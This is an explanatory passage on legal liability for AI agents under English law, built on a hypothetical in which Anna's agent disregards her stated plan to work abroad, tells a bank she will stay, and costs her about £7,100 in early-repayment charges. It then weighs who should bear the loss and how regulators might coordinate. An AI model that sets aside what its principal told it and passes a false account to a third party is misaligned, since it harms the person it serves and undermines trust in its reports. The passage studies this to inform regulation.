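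Anna wants to borrow £250,000 over 25 years and asks her agent for the lowest monthly payment. The bank's agent offers 4.2 per cent fixed for five years, with a charge for leaving early, or 4.5 per cent fixed for two years. It asks whether Anna is likely to move within five years. Her agent checks with her employer's agent, which truthfully replies that her job is permanent. Anna once told her agent that she hoped to work abroad in about two years, but the agent gives more weight to the employer's answer and tells the bank that she will stay.

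The five-year deal costs about £1,347 a month and the two-year deal £1,390, so Anna saves around £1,000 in two years. She then moves abroad and sells the house. She still owes about £238,000, and the bank charges her 3 per cent of that, or roughly £7,100, for repaying early.

At present the agents could not complete such a deal on their own, because Anna would have to sign the mortgage deed and would have at least seven days to consider the offer. But if she trusted her agent, she might sign without noticing the charge.

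Under Jennings's approach, the ordinary mortgage rules would apply even though programs did the bargaining. The bank would have to check that Anna could afford the loan, which she could, and try to achieve good outcomes for its customers. His principle of legal responsibility means that somebody must answer for the mistake, and it cannot be the agents because the law does not treat software as a person. There are several other possibilities under English law.

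| Who might bear the loss | Argument for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | It has a duty to seek good outcomes for customers | Its agent asked a sensible question and got a wrong answer |
| The supplier of Anna's agent | The agent disregarded what Anna had told it | The supplier may call it a general assistant and limit its liability in the contract |
| The model's developer | A weakness in the model may have caused the error | The developer may have no contract with Anna, and claims for purely financial loss are hard to win without one |
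| The employer | Its agent gave an incomplete picture | The answer was true, and nobody asked about a move abroad |
| Anna | She chose the agent and signed the deed | She had told her agent about her plans |

The supplier of Anna's agent looks like the best candidate because it was best placed to prevent the mistake. If arranging mortgages is part of its business, it may also need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders and mortgage brokers. But the outcome would depend on the contract and the facts, and Anna could easily end up paying. Lawmakers could make the supplier compensate her first and then recover the money from anyone else at fault, so she wouldn't have to work out which of four companies to sue.

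Openness about training data would not help much, since the error arose in a conversation between agents. An investigator would need the agents' messages, which three companies hold. The UK's proposed clause on AI agents would probably not apply either, because nobody lost control of an agent and there was no cyberattack.

Sector rules also cover only their own sector. The financial regulator supervises the bank, and perhaps the agent's supplier, but not the employer's agent or the developer of the underlying model. If thousands of agents made the same mistake about permanent jobs when arranging mortgages, renting flats and signing phone contracts, the regulators of finance, housing and telecoms would each see some puzzling complaints. They might all miss the common cause.

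The Australian study of multi-agent systems suggests dealing with this through a shared framework. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares the idea to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators and two air traffic control systems work within such a framework. Companies could likewise agree on how agents identify themselves, what tests they must pass, what they must disclose and how to settle disputes. Anna's bank could then refuse to deal with any agent outside the scheme. But an assistant that also books surgery and flights might have to join a separate scheme in each sector, unless some authority had the power to set common terms across sectors.
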